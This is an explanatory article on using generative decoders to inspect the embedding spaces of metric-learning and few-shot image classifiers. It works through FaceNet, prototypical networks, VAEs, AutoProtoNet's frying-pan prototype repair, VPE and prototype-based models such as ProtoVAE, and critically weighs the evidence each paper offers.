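# Generative decoders for inspecting learned embedding spaces

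## What an embedding space hides and what a decoder shows

A common kind of image-recognition model converts each image into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and then makes decisions by measuring distances between vectors. Many face-recognition systems work this way, as do systems that find the same person again on another camera. People can't tell what a face looks like by reading a list of 128 decimals. Researchers therefore inspect these models with generative decoders, neural networks that approximate the reverse conversion, from vector to image, so people can view points in the embedding space as pictures.

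An encoder is a network that maps an input to a vector, called the input's embedding. The embedding space is the set of all vectors the encoder can produce. Authors usually call it the latent space when the model also has a decoder.

### Training distances to mean something

Metric learning trains an encoder so that distances between embeddings express similarity, most often sameness of class. *Understanding and Exploiting Dependent Variables with Deep Metric Learning* (O' Mahony, Campbell et al., 2020) describes how such a system compares the embedding of a new image with a gallery of stored embeddings and reports a match when the distance falls below a threshold. Adding a category requires only a new gallery entry, whereas an ordinary classifier with a fixed list of outputs needs retraining.

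One widely known way to train such an encoder is the triplet loss, which Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, used for face recognition at Google. Each training example consists of three photographs: an anchor $x^a$, a positive $x^p$ of the same person and a negative $x^n$ of somebody else. With $f$ for the encoder, the loss is

$$L=\sum_i \max\left(0,\ \lVert f(x_i^a)-f(x_i^p)\rVert^2-\lVert f(x_i^a)-f(x_i^n)\rVert^2+\alpha\right)$$

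The number $\alpha$ is a margin, which Schroff and colleagues set to 0.2. Suppose the anchor lies at a squared distance of 0.5 from the positive and 0.6 from the negative. The negative is farther away than the positive, but by less than the margin, so the triplet contributes a loss of 0.1. Once the negative reaches 0.7, the loss is zero and the triplet no longer changes the encoder. Most random triplets satisfy the condition early, so the choice of triplets matters a good deal. The hardest negatives, those closest to the anchor, can make the model collapse to the same output for every face, so Schroff and colleagues preferred negatives that lie farther away than the positive but still inside the margin.

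FaceNet's encoder produces 128 numbers per face and scales each embedding to length 1, so squared distances between embeddings range from 0 to 4. After training on 100 to 200 million face crops of about 8 million people, it reached 99.63% accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard test of whether two photographs show the same person.

The triplet loss uses only identities and distances, and does not determine whether the embedding keeps information about noses, hair or the direction of the light. Schroff and colleagues point out that an earlier loss, which compares images in pairs, encourages all faces of one person to map to a single point. The triplet loss lets them spread over a surface as long as other people's faces stay a margin away. An encoder trained with it may therefore keep information about head pose or lighting, or discard both, and we cannot tell which from the formula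 or the accuracy.

### Few-shot tasks and prototypes

A few-shot task tests an encoder on classes absent from its training data. Each task contains a few labelled images per class, called support images, and further images to classify, called queries. "Way" is the number of classes and "shot" is the number of support images per class, so a 5-way 1-shot task has five classes with one support image each. Few-shot meta-learning trains a model on many such tasks, called episodes. Errors on the queries are used to update the encoder during training and to measure its accuracy during testing (*Distance-Ratio-Based Formulation for Metric Learning*, 2022).

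Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, proposed a very simple rule for such tasks. Each class $k$ gets a prototype $c_k$, the mean of the embeddings of its support images $S_k$:

$$c_k=\frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{x_i\in S_k} f(x_i)$$

The network then turns the distances $d$ from a query $x$ to all the prototypes into probabilities. It does so with a softmax, which exponentiates each negative distance and divides by the sum, so that a near prototype gets a high share:

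$$p(y=k\mid x)=\frac{\exp\left(-d(f(x),c_k)\right)}{\sum_{k'}\exp\left(-d(f(x),c_{k'})\right)}$$

Training lowers the negative log probability of the correct class. Snell and colleagues chose squared Euclidean distance for $d$ because the mean is the vector with the smallest total squared distance to the support embeddings, which makes it their best single representative under that distance. The mean lacks this property under cosine distance, which earlier few-shot work had used and which gave clearly lower accuracy in their experiments.

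For example, suppose the three support images of class A have the two-dimensional embeddings (0, 1), (1, 0) and (2, 2). Their mean, the prototype of A, is (1, 1). Class B has the support embeddings (2, 1), (3, 3) and (4, 2), so its prototype is (3, 2). A query has the embedding (1.5, 2). Its squared distance is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 to A's prototype and 2.25 + 0 = 2.25 to B's. The softmax gives A a probability of $e^{-1.25}/(e^{-1.25}+e^{-2.25})$, about 73%, and B about 27%.

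The prototype at (1, 1) determined the classification, but it is not the embedding of any actual image, so there is no photograph to inspect. The exception is one-shot classification, where the prototype is the single support embedding. In some spaces, no possible image could have the prototype as its embedding. FaceNet's embeddings, for example, all have length 1, but a prototype that averaged two different embeddings would be shorter than 1.

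Snell and colleagues prove that with squared Euclidean distance the rule amounts to a linear classifier on the embedding. Between A and B, only the query's position along the line joining the two prototypes, the direction (2, 1), affects the result. Moving the query at right angles to that line, by (1, −2), puts it at (2.5, 0). Its squared distances become 3.25 and 4.25, but the probabilities stay at 73% and 27%. An embedding can therefore vary a great deal without affecting a given decision, and understanding this decision requires knowing how images change along the direction (2, 1).

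Real embedding spaces are larger. Snell and colleagues tested on Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, where the encoder reduces each 28 × 28 pixel image to 64 numbers. They also tested on miniImageNet, a set of 84 × 84 pixel colour photographs in 100 classes, where the embedding has 1,600 numbers. Accuracy in 5-way tasks was 98.8% with one shot and 99.7% with five on Omniglot, compared with 49.4% and 68.2% on miniImageNet. About half of the one-shot answers on photographs were wrong, and we cannot tell from the scores what the encoder got wrong about them.

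### Neighbours and maps

People have inspected embedding spaces for years without decoders. The simplest tool is a list of nearest neighbours. In *Embedding Projector*, Smilkov, Reif and colleagues (2016) give the example of an engineer who has an embedding of songs and would want "Whole Lotta Love" to be near "Stairway to Heaven" but not near "Let It Go". Their program, a Google web application, lists the neighbours of any point with their distances and maps the whole collection in two or three dimensions.

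The program makes its maps in several ways. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the data vary most and plots the points on two or three of them, which is useful for seeing the overall layout. t-SNE, a non-linear method, tends to keep near neighbours close together and often brings out clusters. When the data are images, the program can draw each point as a small copy of its image.

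Such maps can work well for prototypical networks. Stoff (2024), in *Prototypical Visualization*, a thesis at TU Wien, used these networks to lay out image collections as two-dimensional scatter plots and found the classes at least as well separated as with the other methods he tried. He also notes that any reduction to two dimensions loses information, and that the loss tends to grow with the number of original dimensions. miniImageNet embeddings would go from 1,600 dimensions to 2.

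Even a map that lost no information would show only which items lie close together, so the viewer would have to guess what they have in common. Two birds may sit side by side because of their beaks or because of the green leaves behind them. The users Smilkov and colleagues interviewed wanted to find meaningful directions, but the coordinate axes of a learned embedding typically have no meaning of their own. The Embedding Projector therefore lets a user name two groups of labels, computes the centre of each and uses the line between the centres as an axis. In a collection of short e-mail replies, this revealed a regular relation between phrases that end in a full stop and those that end in an exclamation mark. But the axis only orders existing items. If they differ in many ways at once, the ordering does not isolate the difference that the axis measures. The map also shows a prototype only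 as a dot, with no picture of what it looks like.

### The autoencoder

An autoencoder is an encoder and a decoder trained together to reproduce the input. The encoder compresses an image to a vector, and the decoder produces an image from that vector. Training reduces the reconstruction error, usually the mean squared pixel difference between the input and output images, and doesn't require class labels.

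When the encoder and decoder are both linear, PCA gives the lowest possible reconstruction error, as Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2019) recall in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*. Many other solutions do equally well, because the decoder can undo any rotation of the latent space and produce the same reconstructions. Rolínek and colleagues illustrate this with a face model whose three coordinates stand for head angle, skin brightness and hair length. After a rotation, the first coordinate mixes 0.75 parts angle, 0.25 parts brightness and 0.61 parts hair length, so it no longer has a readable meaning. Good reconstructions are therefore no evidence that any single coordinate is meaningful.

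A plain autoencoder has another weakness for inspection. Its decoder is trained only on the vectors of training images, so nothing constrains what it produces from other vectors, including prototypes and most points between two embeddings.

### The variational autoencoder

The variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, fills in some of that empty space by adding noise. Its encoder produces two vectors for each image, a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$. The decoder receives a random point near the mean,

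$$z=\mu+\sigma\odot\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is fresh noise from a standard normal distribution and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Because the noise enters in this form, training can adjust $\mu$ and $\sigma$ by ordinary gradient descent. The quantity that training maximises, with the weight $\beta$ that later authors added, is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\log p(x\mid z)-\beta\,D_{KL}\left(q(z\mid x)\,\Vert\,p(z)\right)$$

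Here $q(z\mid x)$ is the distribution of points that the encoder assigns to image $x$, and $p(z)$ is a fixed standard normal distribution. The term with $\log p(x\mid z)$ measures reconstruction as the average log-probability of the original image given a point drawn from $q(z\mid x)$. If the decoder's output is the mean of a normal distribution with fixed variance, this term is the negative squared pixel error, up to a scale factor and an additive constant.

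The other term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another. It penalises clouds that stray from the standard normal. For the usual VAE it has an exact form, a sum over the coordinates $j$:

$$D_{KL}=\tfrac12\sum_j\left(\mu_j^2+\sigma_j^2-\log\sigma_j^2-1\right)$$

A coordinate with mean 0 and spread 1 incurs no penalty, but it carries no information about the image. A coordinate with mean 2 and spread 0.1 locates the image precisely and incurs a penalty of about 3.8. Widening the spread to 0.5 lowers the penalty to about 2.3. The factor $\beta$ sets how heavily the penalty counts. At $\beta=1$ the formula is Kingma and Welling's original objective, a lower bound on the log-probability that the model assigns to the image.

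Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) explain in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* why the noise leads training to place similar images next to each other. The penalty pushes the clouds of different images to overlap. Where they overlap, the decoder sometimes receives a point that could equally have come from another image, so its output is partly wrong. The error is small if the two images look alike. With similar images next to each other, a small step in the space produces a small change in the picture.

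At $\beta=1$ the effect can be patchy. Burgess and colleagues trained two VAEs on pictures of a single blurred dot that varied only in horizontal and vertical position. With $\beta=150$ the model used two coordinates, and the dot moved smoothly along each. With $\beta=1$ it spread the dot's position over four coordinates. In places a tiny step in these coordinates made the dot jump, and near the jumps the decoder sometimes drew two dots. Reading a series of decoded images as a gradual change in one property therefore relies on a smoothness that an ordinary VAE only partly provides. Having one coordinate for each factor of variation, as the $\beta=150$ model did, is called disentanglement.

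Allen (2024), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, shows that a higher $\beta$ widens the clouds, which makes them overlap more and blurs the reconstructions. The blur occurs because, when a vector could have come from several images, the output with the lowest expected squared error is their average. In Allen's experiments on simple shapes, lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.001 during training gave both sharp reconstructions and good disentanglement.

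Detail also disappears in a particular order. Burgess and colleagues trained a simplified model to draw a white figure from its true position, size, shape and rotation, while they gradually raised the amount of information the model could pass on, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). At 3.1 nats the drawings showed only the position. Size had appeared by 7.3 nats, shape by 15.4 and rotation by 23.8. Pixel error explains the order, since drawing a figure a few pixels out of place produces more error than drawing the wrong figure in the right place. This is a problem for inspecting classifiers, because class often depends on shape, which the model reproduced only after position and size.

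Rolínek and colleagues describe how a trained VAE typically fills some of its coordinates with noise, and the decoder's output does not depend on those coordinates. They also split the reconstruction error into the part that remains when the decoder receives the mean $\mu$ and the part that the noise adds. Someone inspecting a trained model can avoid the added error by decoding $\mu$, but this does not remove the blur that the decoder learned from training on noisy points.

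A VAE places images close together when their pixels are similar, while a metric-learning encoder does so when their labels match, so only the VAE would place a white dog on snow near a white cat on snow. A decoder attached to a classifier's embedding space is trained to reconstruct pixels from embeddings organized by label. In joint training, the reconstruction loss also changes the encoder and can conflict with the classification loss.

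### Three questions for a decoder

The classifier compares every query with a prototype, a vector that does not correspond to a real image. The nearest real image is a poor substitute because it has its own background and pose. A decoder can render the prototype itself, as in AutoProtoNet, a prototypical network with its own decoder.

Decoding points along a line in the embedding space gives a series of images, called a traversal, that shows what changes in that direction. In the worked example, a traversal along (2, 1) would show the difference that separates A from B, and one along (1, −2) would show variation that doesn't affect the choice between them. Both series could look equally striking, so the reader also needs the classifier's geometry to tell which change affects the choice.

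A decoder's output can show what the encoder has discarded. Suppose the encoder gives the same embedding to two photographs of one person, one lit from the left and the other from the right. The decoder can return only one picture for both, and squared error pushes that picture towards an evenly lit average. Here the shadows are missing because the embedding does not record the direction of the light. Missing shadows do not always mean that the embedding lost this information, however, because a decoder too small to draw shadows would produce the same even light. A decoder can also add details that the embedding lacks. If every face in its training data had two eyes, it will draw two eyes whether or not the embedding contains any information about them.

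## Training a decoder together with a few-shot classifier

*AutoProtoNet* (Sandoval-Segura and Lawson, 2022) trains a decoder together with a prototypical network, so that a person can view each prototype as an image and move it if it looks wrong. The paper demonstrates this on one model, from training to a manual correction.

### The training loop

AutoProtoNet learns from few-shot tasks, like any prototypical network. Each training task has 20 classes with 5 support images and 15 queries per class, so it contains 400 images. Write $f$ for the encoder, $g$ for the decoder and $\lambda$ for the weight on reconstruction. Training repeats these steps:

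1. Draw a batch of $n$ tasks.
2. For each task, encode all the images, support and query alike, and decode the embeddings: $\hat{x}=g(f(x))$.
3. Compute the reconstruction loss $L_R$, the mean squared error between the images and their reconstructions.
4. Compute the prototypes from the support embeddings.
5. Compute the usual classification loss $L_C$ on the queries.
6. Add the two losses: $L=L_C+\lambda L_R$.
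7. Compute the gradient of $L$ for the weights of both networks, average it over the $n$ tasks and update both networks.

Removing the decoder and $L_R$ leaves the ordinary training loop of a prototypical network. Sandoval-Segura and Lawson set $\lambda=1$ and report no other value. They trained for 30 epochs on a single graphics card.

The two losses affect the two networks differently. With $\theta$ for the encoder's weights and $\phi$ for the decoder's, the gradients are

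$$\nabla_\theta L=\nabla_\theta L_C+\lambda\nabla_\theta L_R,\qquad \nabla_\phi L=\lambda\nabla_\phi L_R$$

Only the reconstruction loss trains the decoder, because classification doesn't use it. The encoder has to reduce both losses at once, and they can conflict. For example, two photographs of frying pans, one on a white stove and one on a wooden table, are easier to classify if their embeddings lie close together, but the decoder can redraw the stove and the table only if the embeddings differ.

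As with any plain autoencoder, the loss has no term for the quality of what the decoder produces from an averaged prototype. Sandoval-Segura and Lawson argue, based on how the results look, that training on many tasks was enough to make the space suitable for generating new images. They did not test this separately, for example by re-encoding a decoded prototype and measuring its distance from the original.

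### The networks and the compression

The encoder is a stack of four identical blocks. Each applies 64 small filters to its input, rescales the results (batch normalisation) and halves the width and height (max pooling). An 84 × 84 image shrinks to 42 × 42, 21 × 21, 10 × 10 and then 5 × 5, which leaves 64 × 5 × 5 = 1,600 numbers. A 32 × 32 image ends as a 2 × 2 grid, or 256 numbers. Each of the decoder's four blocks doubles the width and height, with one row and one column of padding added to get from 10 back to 21.

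An 84 × 84 colour image consists of 21,168 numbers, three for each pixel, which is about 13 times as many as its embedding has. For 32 × 32 images the ratio is 12. This is mild compression compared with FaceNet's 128 numbers per face, and it leaves the decoder much more information for reconstructing the image.

The embedding also keeps a rough spatial layout, because each of the 25 grid positions mainly describes one part of the picture. Averaging embeddings therefore averages the images position by position. If one support photograph has a bird in the top left corner and another has it in the bottom right, the prototype mixes bird and background in both corners. A blurred or doubled bird in the decoded image could reflect the prototype the classifier uses, as well as a weakness of the decoder.

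### Accuracy with and without the decoder

Sandoval-Segura and Lawson tested their models on miniImageNet and on CIFAR-FS, a set of 32 × 32 pixel colour images. Each dataset has 100 classes of 600 images, split into 64 classes for training, 16 for validation and 20 for testing. They also trained an autoencoder with AutoProtoNet's architecture on the full ImageNet, using only reconstruction error. To classify images with it, they kept only the encoder and applied the usual nearest-prototype rule. They started a fourth model from this autoencoder's weights and then trained it in the same way as AutoProtoNet.

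The table gives accuracy on 5-way 5-shot test tasks, with 95% confidence intervals. Guessing would score 20%.

| Model | miniImageNet | CIFAR-FS |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypical network | 70.20 ± 0.52% | 80.31 ± 0.51% |
| AutoProtoNet | 70.61 ± 0.52% | 80.16 ± 0.52% |
| AutoProtoNet started from the ImageNet autoencoder | 70.76 ± 0.51% | 79.65 ± 0.52% |
| ImageNet autoencoder, reconstruction only | 36.83 ± 0.48% | 46.08 ± 0.58% |

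Adding the decoder raised accuracy by 0.41 points on miniImageNet and lowered it by 0.15 on CIFAR-FS. The intervals overlap on both datasets, so the decoder had no measurable effect on accuracy. One possible reason is that a single 5-way decision uses at most four directions of the embedding space, which leaves the others free to encode visual detail. Sandoval-Segura and Lawson had expected a gain because the encoder now had to record more about each image, and they concluded that features useful for reconstruction are not always useful for classification. They report one accuracy per model and no repeated training runs, so they could have missed a small effect in either direction.

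The autoencoder had an advantage on miniImageNet, a subset of ImageNet, because it had already trained on pictures from the test classes, although without their labels. It still reached only 36.83%. An embedding can thus hold enough information to redraw a picture without placing pictures of the same class near one another.

### What the prototypes looked like

To inspect the prototypes, Sandoval-Segura and Lawson took a 5-way 5-shot validation task from each dataset, averaged the embeddings of each class and decoded each average. They did this with all three models that had decoders and compared the images by eye.

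The AutoProtoNet paper judges the model's images on miniImageNet to be about as good as those of the models with ImageNet training, even though AutoProtoNet was not trained on these classes. On CIFAR-FS, it finds the generated images generally too blurry to help a person decide whether the model has learned an adequate representation of a class, and it attributes part of the problem to the small, low-resolution originals. Training on squared error also encourages blur.

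On miniImageNet, AutoProtoNet's prototypes come from a space that supports about 71% accuracy, and the autoencoder's come from one that supports about 37%. If the two sets of decoded images look equally good, a person can't tell from them which model classifies better. A clear picture of a prototype is therefore weak evidence that the prototype separates its class from the others. The comparison was also informal, because the paper contains no measure of image quality and nobody outside the project tried to name the classes from the decoded images.

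### Repairing the frying pan

After training, the encoder and decoder weights stay fixed, and only the prototypes change from task to task. A user can correct the model on a new task by moving a prototype. Sandoval-Segura and Lawson call this prototype refinement and tried it on objects they had at home.

They photographed door knobs, frying pans, light switches, oranges and water bottles with an iPhone 12. One photograph of each object formed the support set of a 5-way 1-shot task, and ten more of each made a validation set of 50. They chose a support photograph of the frying pan's back so that the decoded prototype would have the wrong features.

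The repair required one new photograph, of a frying pan the right way round. Let $c$ be the original prototype and $p$ the embedding of the new photograph. The decoder produces images from points on the line between them:

$$\hat{x}_\alpha=g\big((1-\alpha)\,c+\alpha\,p\big),\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1$$

The decoded image shows the original prototype at $\alpha=0$ and the decoder's reconstruction of the new photograph at $\alpha=1$. A person picked one of ten such images, and the vector it was decoded from became the new prototype for frying pans.

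Accuracy on the 50 photographs rose from 80% to 98%. All ten of the original errors were frying pans, and the model now recognised all of them. The one new error was a door knob that the model had classified correctly before the repair. Only the frying-pan prototype had moved, so the door knob must now lie closest to it. Moving a prototype shifts the boundaries with every other class, and the decoded image of the new prototype did not show this side effect.

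### Was the decoder needed?

The experiment shows that moving a bad prototype towards a better example can fix a classifier, but it is much less clear whether the fix required the decoder.

Sandoval-Segura and Lawson had introduced the fault deliberately, so they knew where to look when they repaired it. They also didn't need a decoded image to find it, because the task was one-shot and the single support photograph plainly showed the back of a frying pan. A decoder should be more useful when there are several support images, but they did not try refinement in that setting.

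The paper also doesn't compare its method with the simplest alternative, which is to add the new photograph to the support set of an ordinary prototypical network. The new prototype would be the mean of the two embeddings, $(c+p)/2$, which is the point at $\alpha=1/2$. Replacing the bad photograph with the good one gives the point at $\alpha=1$. Neither option requires a decoder or a person to choose among images. Since the paper gives accuracy only for the original prototype and the chosen one, the whole gain of 18 points might come from the extra photograph. A fair test would compare the chosen point with both alternatives on many classes, and would use people who didn't know which prototype was faulty.

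The evidence is also limited. Ten frying pans were classified correctly after one prototype moved, so the result is closer to a single observation than to ten. Both "frying pan" and "orange" are in miniImageNet's training split, so the repair involved a class that the encoder had already learned to separate from others, whereas the method is meant for unfamiliar classes. Sandoval-Segura and Lawson argue that ambiguous prototypes would arise naturally for new classes if the training data were unsuitable. This is plausible, but they did not test such a case.

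They acknowledge that the validation set is small and leave a larger one to future work. They also planned a study with human subjects to find out whether images of prototypes help people understand the classifier's results, but the paper does not include it. As of October 2026, there appears to be no published follow-up, replication or human study of AutoProtoNet. dblp's *Wallace E. Lawson* page lists Lawson's publications up to April 2024, including another 2022 paper on interactive meta-learning but no sequel to this one.

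AutoProtoNet is a plain autoencoder. Sandoval-Segura and Lawson suggest trying a VAE next, hoping for a space better suited to detailed images. A VAE might well improve the points between embeddings, which matter for prototypes and interpolation. It is less clear that it would sharpen detail, because a VAE's noise tends to cause blur. Sandoval-Segura and Lawson also propose adding decoders to other few-shot classifiers, such as Relation Networks, which learn their own similarity measure.

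### Decoding to a canonical image

Sandoval-Segura and Lawson name the model in *Variational Prototyping-Encoder* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2019) as the earlier model closest to theirs. Kim and colleagues worked on traffic signs and company logos, where each class has an official design. They call this design the prototype, but "canonical image" is a clearer name here because the prototype in a prototypical network is not an image.

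The model, VPE for short, is a VAE with a different target. Its encoder receives a photograph $x$ of a sign, perhaps blurred, tilted or badly lit, and its decoder has to produce the canonical image $t$ of that sign. Training minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\log p(t\mid z)+D_{KL}\left(q(z\mid x)\,\Vert\,p(z)\right)$$

An ordinary VAE would have $x$ in place of $t$. Using $t$ encourages the encoder to discard details that AutoProtoNet's encoder has to keep, such as darkness and blur. A dark photograph and a blurred photograph of the same stop sign must both lead to the same clean drawing, so recording these details does not improve the reconstruction. The loss has no embedding distances or separate classification term. Photographs of one class end up together because they share a target, and signs that look alike end up near each other because their targets look alike.

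Kim and colleagues discard the decoder for one-shot classification of new classes. They encode each class's canonical image, a drawing that is its only example, and assign a photograph to the class whose canonical image has the nearest embedding.

The paper compares VPE with three metric-learning methods, though not with prototypical networks, and with a plain VAE of the same architecture. All the models produced 300-dimensional embeddings. The table gives accuracy on classes absent from training. "Best rival" is the most accurate metric-learning method on each test. The next column shows VPE at the same image size, trained with randomly rotated and flipped images. The strongest VPE also has a spatial transformer, a module that learns to straighten the image, and uses larger inputs for traffic signs.

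| Test | Best rival | VPE, same image size | Strongest VPE | Plain VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, same dataset | 53.30% | 69.46% | 83.79% | 22.24% |
| Traffic signs, Chinese dataset | 58.75% | 63.91% | 71.80% | 29.04% |
| Logos, FlickrLogos-32 | 40.95% | 50.25% | 53.53% | 27.31% |
| Logos, TopLogo-10 | 36.62% | 41.82% | 57.75% | 18.59% |

Kim and colleagues highlight the strongest version of VPE, but part of its lead comes from additions that the rivals lacked. At equal image size, the lead ranges from about 5 to 16 points. It also depends on rotating and flipping both the photograph and its canonical image. This can make a right-pointing arrow point another way, so the encoder in effect trains on signs that don't exist. Without this step, VPE scored 27.34% on FlickrLogos-32, well below the best rival.

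The plain VAE did badly on every test, as the ImageNet autoencoder did in Sandoval-Segura and Lawson's experiment. Both results suggest that the choice of target matters more than having a decoder. AutoProtoNet gets its class structure from the classification loss, while VPE gets it from the canonical images.

VPE's decoder is less suitable for inspection. For classes from the training set, it produced clean signs despite motion blur, poor lighting and low resolution. A clean sign shows that the encoder identified the class, but not whether the embedding also contains information about the background or lighting, because the target never includes them. For new classes, the drawings were inaccurate. They often showed the right general type of sign, such as the red circle of a prohibition sign or the red triangle of a warning, with blobs roughly where the symbol should be. This suggests that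 the encoder captures the outline of an unfamiliar sign better than its contents.

The approach also requires a canonical image for every training class. Traffic authorities publish official signs, but there is no official frying pan.

### Later few-shot models with decoders

*Prototypical Variational Autoencoder for Few-shot 3D Point Cloud Object Detection* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) provides a partial test, in another field, of Sandoval-Segura and Lawson's proposal to use a VAE. Its models were trained to find furniture and other objects in 3D scans from a few labelled examples. A scan is a cloud of points, so the decoder produces points in space instead of pixels.

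Tang and colleagues' model has some prototypes that represent local shapes, such as an open semicircle that recurs in chair seats and sinks, and others that represent whole classes of object. The model replaces the VAE's usual standard normal distribution with a set of distributions, one centred on each prototype, so the penalty pulls each embedding towards a prototype.

They compared learning the prototypes with no decoder, with a plain autoencoder and with a VAE. The score was average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and here counts a detection as correct only if the predicted and true boxes overlap enough. With five examples per new class and the stricter overlap requirement, the local-shape prototypes scored 17.17 without a decoder, 19.16 with an autoencoder and 22.18 with a VAE. The class prototypes scored 19.16, 21.45 and 21.91, in the same order. Across all eight comparisons, adding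 an autoencoder raised the score by 0.4 to 4.1 points, and replacing it with a VAE raised it by another 0.1 to 3.0.

The decoder helped here, whereas AutoProtoNet's accuracy hardly changed. The task may explain the difference. A detector must find an object's location and size, and an embedding from which the decoder can rebuild the shape retains that information. Classifying the object in a photograph depends less on such detail. The smallest gains could be noise, because Tang and colleagues give no error margins for this comparison.

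The scores also don't measure whether a VAE gives people better pictures of prototypes. Tang and colleagues decoded their class prototypes into clouds of 256 points, which they describe as abstractions of each class's general appearance, but they don't report testing whether people can recognise them. Their detector doesn't need the decoders after training. As in VPE, the decoders served mainly to improve the embedding.

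*Hybrid Feature Collaborative Reconstruction Network for Few-Shot Fine-Grained Image Classification* (2024) describes a decoder used only for inspection, not for classification. The classifier rebuilds the features of a query from the support images of each class, and a separately trained decoder turns the rebuilt features into 84 × 84 pixel images. In the example task, features rebuilt from the correct class gave an image close to the original query, while those rebuilt from the other four classes gave very different images. The decoded images also showed that one method of rebuilding recovered colour and brightness better, and another recovered contours and position better. Decoding the features rebuilt from each class comes closer to explaining a decision than decoding a single prototype, because the viewer can compare the correct class with its competitors. The evidence is again a figure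 that the researchers judged by eye.

Some researchers explain few-shot classifiers without generating images. Hess and Ditzler (2023), in *ProtoShotXAI*, explore a model's latent space with a prototypical few-shot architecture. They change features of a query and record how the model's response to examples of a class changes. *Interpretable Few-Shot Image Classification via Prototypical Concept-Guided Mixture of LoRA Experts* (2025) presents a model that highlights matching regions in the query and the support images. The viewer sees only real photographs, without the blur or added details that a decoder can introduce. The highlights show where the model found a match, but the viewer still has to guess which property of the region matched.

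## Building a classifier from prototypes that can be decoded

A few-shot classifier computes new prototypes for each task by averaging support embeddings. A classifier with fixed classes can instead learn its prototypes along with its other weights and use the same ones for every image. If the model also has a decoder, people can view each prototype as a picture, and the model uses that prototype's vector in every decision. Researchers call such models self-explainable, as opposed to models explained afterwards with a separate tool.

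### Prototypes as trainable weights

Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, built an early model of this kind. An autoencoder with encoder $f$ converts an image to an embedding $z=f(x)$. A prototype layer holds $m$ vectors $p_1,\dots,p_m$ of the same length and computes the squared distance from $z$ to each. The score of class $k$ is a weighted sum of these distances,

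$$s_k=\sum_{j=1}^{m} w_{kj}\,\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2$$

and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training sets the weights $w_{kj}$ too. A strongly negative weight ties prototype $j$ to class $k$, because an image far from $p_j$ then gets a low score for that class. With one prototype per class, a weight of −1 for its own class and 0 for the others, the rule becomes the nearest-prototype rule of a prototypical network.

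The loss has four terms:

$$L=E+\lambda R+\lambda_1R_1+\lambda_2R_2$$

$E$ is the classification loss and $R$ the reconstruction error. The other two terms control where the prototypes lie among the $n$ training embeddings:

$$R_1=\frac1m\sum_{j}\min_i\lVert p_j-f(x_i)\rVert^2,\qquad R_2=\frac1n\sum_{i}\min_j\lVert f(x_i)-p_j\rVert^2$$

$R_1$ is small when every prototype lies near some training embedding. $R_2$ is small when every training embedding lies near some prototype.

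Without these terms, a prototype can land anywhere that makes the distances useful for classification, even far from every training embedding, where the decoder is untrained and can produce nonsense. $R_1$ moves the prototype close to a training embedding. Because the decoder is continuous, a prototype close enough to that embedding decodes to a similar image.

Li and colleagues tested this on computer-drawn cars seen from 11 angles, with the angle as the class. Without $R_1$, the decoded prototypes did not look like real images. With $R_1$ but without $R_2$, some prototypes resembled one another and the set did not cover the range of inputs.

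The design barely reduced accuracy. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a model with 15 prototypes and 40-number embeddings reached 99.22%, compared with 99.23% for a conventional network of similar size. On the cars it reached 93.5%, compared with 94.2% for a network without the decoder and prototypes. The car test set has only 154 images, so the gap is one image.

The decoded car prototypes all had the same average colour. Li and colleagues concluded that colour was unimportant to the network's classification of the angle. But $R_2$ could produce the same result, because it penalises squared distances and so pulls each prototype towards the average of the cars around it, whether or not the classifier uses colour. $R_2$ could also explain why their prototypes for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, had lost stripes and collars.

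### A Gaussian around each prototype

*ProtoVAE* (Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues, 2022) replaced the plain autoencoder with a VAE and set three requirements for a self-explainable model. The model is transparent if it classifies with concepts people can view as images, without using a complex black box for that step. It is diverse if the concepts carry non-overlapping information. It is trustworthy if it matches the accuracy of a comparable black-box model, gives similar explanations for similar images, and identifies the input features that contributed to the prediction.

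Each class $k$ has $M$ prototypes $\phi_{k1},\dots,\phi_{kM}$, five or ten in their experiments. As in any VAE, the encoder outputs $\mu$ and $\sigma$, and the decoder receives a random point $z$. The classifier compares the same $z$ with every prototype:

$$s(k,j)=\log\frac{\lVert z-\phi_{kj}\rVert^2+1}{\lVert z-\phi_{kj}\rVert^2+\epsilon}$$

With $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, the similarity is high near the prototype and falls towards zero as the distance from it grows. A linear layer converts all the similarities into class scores.

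The loss adds three parts, $L_{pred}+L_{orth}+L_{VAE}$. The first is the usual classification loss. The second keeps the prototypes of one class apart:

$$L_{orth}=\sum_k\lVert\bar\Phi_k^{T}\bar\Phi_k-I\rVert_F^2$$

The columns of $\bar\Phi_k$ are the prototypes of class $k$ minus their mean. The term penalises prototypes that lie in the same direction from the class centre, and also prototypes that collapse onto the centre itself. The third part, for an image $x$ of class $k$ with reconstruction $\hat x$, is

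$$L_{VAE}=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\sum_{j}\frac{s(k,j)}{\sum_l s(k,l)}\,D_{KL}\big(\mathcal N(\mu,\sigma)\,\Vert\,\mathcal N(\phi_{kj},I)\big)$$

Like the 3D detector of Tang and colleagues, ProtoVAE replaces the single standard normal distribution with a normal distribution centred on each prototype. The KL penalty pulls the encoder's distribution for an image towards the prototypes of the image's class, with the largest weight on the most similar prototype. Gautam and colleagues describe this as a mixture of VAEs that share one encoder and one decoder. The penalty has much of the effect of $R_1$ and $R_2$ because it keeps prototypes and embeddings close together.

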